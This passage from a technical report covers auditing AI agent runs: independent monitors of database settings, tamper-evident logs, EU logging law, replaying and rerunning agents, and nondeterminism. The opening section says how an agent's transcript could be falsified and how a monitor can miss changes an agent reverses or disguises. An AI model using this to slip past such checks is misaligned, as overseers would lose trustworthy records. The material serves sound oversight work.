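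Records of a system's state should therefore also come from a source that the agent can't write to. For the PostgreSQL server, a monitoring program on another machine could use its own account to read the table of settings every few minutes and save the results where the agent can't access them. A reviewer can then compare these results with the transcript. If a setting changed without a matching action in the transcript, the transcript may be incomplete. If the transcript contains an edit but the setting never changed, either the edit failed or the record of it is false.

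Such a monitor complements a hash chain:

| Problem | Hash chain, with the last hash held elsewhere | Separate record of the settings |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody changes 500 to 300 in the log a month later | Reveals it | Reveals it, if the old readings still exist |
| The scaffold didn't record a script that raised `work_mem` | Misses it | Reveals it |
| The scaffold recorded a restart that never happened | Misses it | Reveals it, because `shared_buffers` is still 128 MB |
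| Somebody deletes the words "25% of memory" from the log | Reveals it | Misses it |

The monitor misses any change that the agent reverses between two readings. An agent with full control of the server could also change what the server reports, so the agent's permissions matter as much as the monitor's location.

Dai and colleagues tested a second record of this kind. Their test environment kept its own log of everything that passed between the scaffold and the model, and of every program started and file changed. Simple programs compared this log with the scaffold's record. With all the rules fixed in advance, the programs detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. They had needed some tuning since an earlier test, in which, allowing for the exceptions named beforehand, they wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, mostly because of one harmless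 difference in how scaffolds save the last tool output.

The log of the model's traffic wasn't enough by itself. In another test, the researchers told the model that a failed software test had passed and put the same false result in the scaffold's record. The log of the model's traffic also contained the false result, because the model had received it. The log of programs still held the test's failure code, and the false result could be detected from it in all 11 runs that had one. For a database agent, this is a good reason to record the server's settings as well as the conversation.

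An operator who controls both logs can still falsify them. In one set of runs in this study, the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls matched the second log exactly. The runs lasted at most seven minutes each, so it is unclear how well the comparison would work on runs that take days.

### Legal duties to keep logs

The European Union's AI Act requires some logging, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and safety components of products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 12*, the official text of the main provision, requires high-risk systems to technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system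 in use. The article sets minimum log contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification.

Articles 19 and 26 require logs to be kept. Providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the text in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, have a similar duty under Article 26(6), also with a six-month minimum, according to the appliedAI Institute.

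None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

Most configuration agents will probably fall outside these rules. Under the same regulation, a system used solely for performance optimisation unrelated to safety isn't a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that tunes a web application's database has little to do with safety, but one that adjusts the control software of an electricity grid could well be covered.

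Article 12's duty to record events doesn't require even a high-risk system to keep every prompt and response. It also doesn't require a hash chain or a comparison of the log with a second source, and Zhao points out that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. A log with the time and value of every setting change, plus errors and restarts, might satisfy Article 12 without including any prompts. An auditor could use that log to establish when `max_connections` rose to 500, but not whether the model had received the warning about many sessions.

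## Replaying, rerunning and rebuilding a configuration

From a complete, accurate and unaltered log of the PostgreSQL run, the operator can learn that the agent set 500 connections, but not whether it would do so again. "Reproducing a run" can mean several different tests, and a run can pass one and fail another.

In a replay, the operator runs the scaffold again and feeds it the recorded responses instead of calling the model. In a rerun, the model generates new responses to the same task. In a rebuild, a new agent has to produce the configuration from a written description alone.

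| Test | What success shows | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Given the same responses, the scaffold and the analysis produce the same result | Every response and the request it answered, the tool results, the scaffold's exact code, and any times or random numbers it used |
| Rerun | The model tends to make the same choice in this scaffold | The starting prompt, the tool descriptions, the model's name and settings, and a copy of the machine as it was at the start |
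| Rebuild | The description is enough for a new agent to recover the configuration | The description, and a snapshot of the original settings in force to compare with the result |

The QuantHarness replays, for example, reused a saved proposal, so their success doesn't show whether a model would make that proposal again. A failed rerun isn't evidence against the original transcript either, because an agent that picked 500 connections the first time could pick 300 the next. A successful rebuild can also mislead. One JutulGPT rebuild may have matched the reference's fluid density only because both agents let the simulator set it.

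### What a replay can test

A replay needs no model calls, and it is the right test when the code around the model has changed. In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used one to repair an experiment in which language models traded a simulated stock under rules such as a daily limit on price changes. Each session had 30 decisions. After each one, a program accepted or rejected the order and updated the account, and the next prompt included the new balance. An invalid response ended the session.

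The main experiments ran on 29 and 30 September 2026. Two days later, an audit found that 116 sessions had wrongly ended after the model Kimi K3 gave a complete answer. The answer had arrived as a stream of pieces, but the researchers' program expected a single block. Because the researchers had kept the raw replies, they could decode them properly, apply the original checks and replay each session up to the point where it had stopped. They then asked the model for the remaining decisions, and 115 of the 116 sessions ran to the end. Without the raw replies, they would have had to drop the sessions or ask the model again, and it might have answered differently.

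The repaired sessions are part replay and part rerun, so their responses come from different dates. If the provider had changed the model between those dates, a session could contain decisions from two models. The researchers warn about the later date and keep the original results separately.

Luo and colleagues also state which responses they can't supply. For the new experiments, they released the prompts, the account states and the text of the answers, including invalid ones, but not the private wrappers in which the answers arrived. Outsiders can replay the sessions but probably can't repeat the decoding that recovered the 116 answers. In an older experiment, three models judged whether 800 trades showed signs of market manipulation. For the full set, only average scores for groups of trades remain, so a reader can average those scores again but can't check most of the individual judgments.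 A full trade-by-trade comparison is possible only for smaller logged subsets, one of which has 90 trades.

### When a replay has no recorded answer

A replay works only as long as the scaffold sends the same requests as in the original run. Suppose a developer changes the PostgreSQL scaffold so that it sends the model the last 50 lines of a benchmark's output instead of the last 200. The first 11 calls come before the benchmark and replay normally. Request 12 contains the shortened output, so it differs from the recorded request and the log has no response to it.

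If the scaffold returns the old response 12 because it is next in order, that response may refer to a line that is no longer in the request, and the rest of the replay would test a conversation that never took place. Calling the live model instead would turn everything from that point into a rerun. The safest option is to stop and report the first request that changed.

Exact matching can also stop a replay for trivial reasons, such as a changed time or random file name in the prompt, so the scaffold has to reuse the recorded values. Matching on too few fields can return the wrong response. In the older *ReguSim* experiments, a cache looked up saved responses by only model, prompt and system prompt, so a request that differed just in its temperature would get the old response. Such a cache would also return the same response each time a prompt was rerun, so anyone who wants to measure variation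 has to turn it off.

Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, propose a remedy that they call execution lineage. The developer divides the work into steps with declared inputs, and the system computes an identity for each one:

identity of a step = hash(the step's definition, its inputs, the identities of the steps it depends on)

The system reuses a step's saved result unless the step's identity has changed, in which case it reruns that step and everything that depends on it. Suppose the PostgreSQL work has three steps: measure the memory, choose the settings and run the benchmark. A change to the benchmark requires rerunning only the last step, but a different memory figure requires choosing the settings again and then rerunning the benchmark.

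Rosen and Rosen, of the company ThruWire, tested this on a policy memo about remote healthcare, with three runs per condition. They first changed some material on staff recruitment that was unrelated to the memo. The lineage system left the memo unchanged in all three runs. An ordinary agent, given the old memo and the current sources, rewrote it every time and added the recruitment material in two runs. When the researchers also told the agent what had changed, it added the material in all three.

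They then added a budget limit to one of the intermediate documents. Every system included the limit in the final memo, but only the lineage system kept the memo fully consistent with the intermediate documents. It took 74 seconds, while the ordinary agents took 39 and 31.

The first result follows almost directly from the design, because the lineage system had a list of what the memo depended on and nothing on the list had changed. The method fails if something is missing from that list. If a provider updates a model under the same name, or a backup job slows down a benchmark, the identity stays the same and the system reuses a result when it shouldn't. The steps also have to be fixed in advance, so the method suits the solver tuner of You and colleagues better than an agent with a command line.

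### Why a rerun can differ at temperature zero

The same request can give different responses even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the token with the highest score. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported asking an open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per response. The model gave 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the point where they gave Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

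Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the difference to the order in which the server adds numbers. A model computes its scores by adding many numbers, and the computer rounds after each addition because it stores only a limited number of digits. Suppose it keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 each time it adds a 4, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 1,000 (rounded from 1,004) and 8, which add up to 1,008 and round to 1,010.

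The order depends partly on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server is processing together. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two processors. With one request, the server splits the sum so that both processors have work, then combines the two halves, as in the second calculation above. With four requests, each processor handles whole sums and adds from left to right. The scores for one customer's request can therefore depend on how many other customers are using the server at that moment.

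This variation comes from changes in the number of other requests, which the customer can neither see nor control. A common explanation was that processors finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab points out that the same multiplication on the same data, repeated 1,000 times, gives exactly the same result.

Most of the rounding differences don't affect the text, because they change it only when two tokens have nearly equal scores and a tiny shift reverses their order. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a shared server, with 512 tokens per response. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some responses matched in full. After the first difference, most pairs of responses had almost no further consecutive matching tokens, because the model chooses each token based on the text so far.

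In an agent loop, the difference also affects what the tools return. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs at temperature zero in which a model had to change the same part of Django, a program for building websites. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. It then planned to search for a particular class in one run and to check the source code in the other. It searched a single file in the first run and a whole directory in the second, so the scaffold returned different results and the next requests differed as well. The first run failed because the model put the new code in the wrong place, while the second succeeded.

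In the PostgreSQL run, one changed word could similarly determine whether the agent opens the page on memory before it chooses `max_connections`. If it doesn't, the warning about many sessions won't be in its context when it makes that choice.

### How the differences add up

Suppose two runs match at each step with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps. The probability that all 100 steps match is

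0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

or about 37%. For 10 steps it is 90%, and for 300 steps it is 5%.

For some models, 0.99 may be too high. In the Feynman test, the most common response made up at most 7.8% of the total, so two responses picked at random were identical less than 8% of the time. Each response was only 1,000 tokens long, and an agent can write that much in a few steps.

Treating the steps as independent is a simplification, because the risk of a mismatch is concentrated at decisions where two tokens almost tie. If 98 steps always match and the other two each match 60% of the time, all 100 match in 36% of cases. This is nearly the same as the figure under independence, but a researcher could find those two decisions and study them. Server load also tends to last longer than one step. Suppose half of all pairs of runs take place under light load and match throughout, while the other half match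 with probability 0.98 at each step. The average match rate per step is still 0.99, but 57% of the pairs match in full.

Once two runs differ at one step, later steps are also much less likely to match. If each step had an independent 99% chance of matching, two 100-step runs would match at 99 steps on average, but at only about 63 if no step matched after the first difference.

### Different paths to the same configuration

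Two runs can follow different paths and still end in the same configuration. An agent may check the memory first in one run and the configuration file first in another, but may arrive at 4 GB both times because the documentation recommends 25% of memory. A word-for-word comparison of the transcripts would make the agent look less consistent than it is.

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026), six models attempted 19 office tasks, such as looking up a contact and scheduling a meeting, ten times each at temperature 1.0. On a consistency scale where 1 means identical, the order of tool calls scored 0.87 and the values supplied to the tools scored 0.69. Fewer than 5% of the final messages matched exactly. When two runs differed in their tool calls, the first difference came in the first two steps 60% of the time. Agents were more often correct on tasks where they used the same tools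 in the same order each time, but variation in the supplied values did not predict failure.

This last result is less reassuring for configuration. In Yagubyan's tasks, the values often differed in harmless ways, such as the wording of a search. When an agent edits a configuration file, the value it passes to the tool contains the setting itself, so two runs could call the same tool but set 300 connections in one and 500 in the other.

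The supplied values were also less consistent for vague requests (a score of 0.52) than for clear ones (0.72). "A busy web application" gives little indication of the number of clients, so the 500 connections are probably a less stable choice than the 4 GB, for which the documentation gives a rule.

Comparing only final verdicts can hide real differences. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) reports sets of runs with identical setups in which a clinical agent placed different medical orders but the verdict stayed the same. Two database configurations can likewise pass the same load test with very different memory limits. Comparing snapshots of the effective configuration alongside the benchmark scores makes more sense.

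### What deterministic serving costs

A server can remove this source of variation by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 Feynman responses were identical. But the server can then no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. In another of the company's tests, generating 1,000 short responses this way took 55 seconds instead of 26. Improving one component reduced the time to 42 seconds.

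LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar deterministic mode for SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. In one test with 50 trials, the normal mode produced 18 different outputs and the deterministic mode produced one. The deterministic mode was 34% slower on average, and LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

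Researchers have since tried to make deterministic generation faster. Gond and colleagues found that one deterministic request could slow down all the others on a server. A server with 11 ordinary requests generated 931 tokens per second, but only 415 when one of the 11 had to be deterministic. Their system first generates text the fast, nondeterministic way, then checks it in blocks of a fixed size and goes back to the last matching token if it finds a difference. More than half of the requests needed no correction.

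Zhao and colleagues instead keep the batch size constant by padding each batch with dummy entries during text generation. In their test, one generation step took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with fixed-order operations, and 32.6 with their method, which is still 68% longer than normal.

The guarantee these methods offer holds only if the model weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of the model among processors stay the same, so a rerun next year on newer chips could differ. *Vosti* (2026) adds that consistent arithmetic isn't enough if the server's scheduler or its store of earlier computations supplies different inputs. Customers of a hosted model can't use any of these methods unless the provider offers them.

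Repeated runs on a deterministic server also don't show how probable a value was. The server would return 500 connections in all ten runs even if 300 were almost as probable, and an extra space in the prompt might change all ten to 300. SGLang's deterministic mode is a good compromise because it accepts a seed with each request at temperatures above zero. Ten different seeds then give a sample of ten runs, and anyone with the same setup can repeat each model response exactly, provided the tools also return the same results.

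Lowering the temperature to zero can change the agent's performance too. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one programming model solved 31.4% of tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero. An operator who plans to run an agent at its usual temperature should therefore test it at that temperature.

### Changes outside the model's sampling

A provider can update or withdraw a hosted model. After a withdrawal, nobody outside the company can rerun the task with that model, although a replay still works. Researchers who use an open model can avoid this by keeping a copy of its weights. Recording the requested and returned model names helps, but Luo and colleagues, who sent their requests through a gateway, note that its model names don't establish which model answered. They limit their findings to the dates on which they used the service.

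An agent that installs the newest version of a package will get a different version next year, possibly with different defaults. Documentation pages may also have changed. The scaffold can give the agent saved copies of the pages it opened in the first run, but in a rerun the agent may open a page that wasn't saved.

The first run also changes the machine, which causes a less obvious problem. If the rerun starts on the same server, the configuration file already contains 4 GB and 500 connections, and the agent may leave those values alone. The rerun then seems to confirm the first run's choices, although the agent never made them again. The operator can prevent this by restoring a copy of the disk from before the first run. Even then, other programs on the machine and data left in memory can affect the benchmark scores.

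To tell such changes from ordinary variation, the operator needs several runs from each date. Suppose 7 of 10 runs set 500 connections now. If 5 of 10 do so a year later, chance easily explains the difference. If only 1 of 10 does, something has probably changed, since chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. The operator can then restore the old packages, the saved pages and the disk one at a time to find out which one matters. If none does, the most likely cause is a change in the hosted model, which the operator can't test if the old version is no longer available.

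### What to report instead of one transcript

A complete transcript can establish in detail what happened in one run. The same model, prompt and machine could have produced many different runs, and more detail about one doesn't show what would have happened in the others. To estimate how often the agent makes a particular choice, researchers have to repeat the run and count how many times it does.

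If the agent makes a choice in k of n runs, and p = k/n, the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For the choice of 500 connections, it gives these results:

| Runs that set 500 connections | Interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 21% to 100% |
| 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |
| 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| 70 of 100 | 60% to 78% |

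A single transcript with 500 connections could therefore come from an agent that makes this choice in only about a fifth of its runs. Inconsistent results are also common in practice. Bjarnason and colleagues ran agents on 500 programming tasks, ten times each in 12 setups, for a total of 60,000 runs. In one setup, the agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. With five attempts per task, it would solve 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. It would therefore have mixed results on about 37% of the tasks, and a single transcript of a task would not show whether it was one of them.

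The interval assumes that the runs are independent and take place under the same conditions. Ten runs in one afternoon are evidence about one task and about the model as the provider served it that afternoon. The agent may be much more or less consistent on another operator's database.

Single runs are more useful when there are many tasks. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) compares two versions of several bug-fixing agents, mainly with one run per bug, and repeats some experiments to measure the variation. This design can show that one version fixes more bugs overall, but any particular bug may count as fixed by luck. Detecting small differences between agents requires repeated runs even with many tasks. Over the 500 programming tasks, the scores of identical agents varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across ten rounds. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that,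 with typical variation, reliably detecting an improvement of 2 points takes about 9 full rounds per agent, and detecting one of 1 point takes 36.

Researchers should report related settings together. Suppose ten reruns of the PostgreSQL task gave these results:

| `max_connections` | `work_mem` | Runs | Total if each client runs one full-size sort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 MB | 4 | 500 MB |
| 500 | 4 MB | 3 | 2,000 MB |
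| 300 | 4 MB | 3 | 1,200 MB |

The most common values are 500 for `max_connections` and 4 MB for `work_mem`. A report that gave only these values would describe a configuration that appeared in 3 of 10 runs and had the highest memory demand. With the full table and a transcript of each run, a reader can also check whether the agent calculated the total memory demand in the four runs where it lowered `work_mem`.

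The report should also include failed runs. In the trading experiment, Kimi K3 finished 116 of 150 sessions, and the program rejected an average of 18.9% of its orders in the finished sessions. Luo and colleagues calculated that the missing sessions could have moved this average to anywhere from 14.2% to 36.9%.

It isn't always obvious whether a failed run counts as a different choice. In each of three sets of five identical runs in *Same Patient, Different Order*, the agent placed a referral four times. In the fifth run it tried to place one, but the order was malformed, and the retry repeated the mistake. The count of placed referrals, 4 out of 5, is more useful to somebody who depends on the result, while the count of attempts, 5 out of 5, is more useful to somebody studying the model's decisions.
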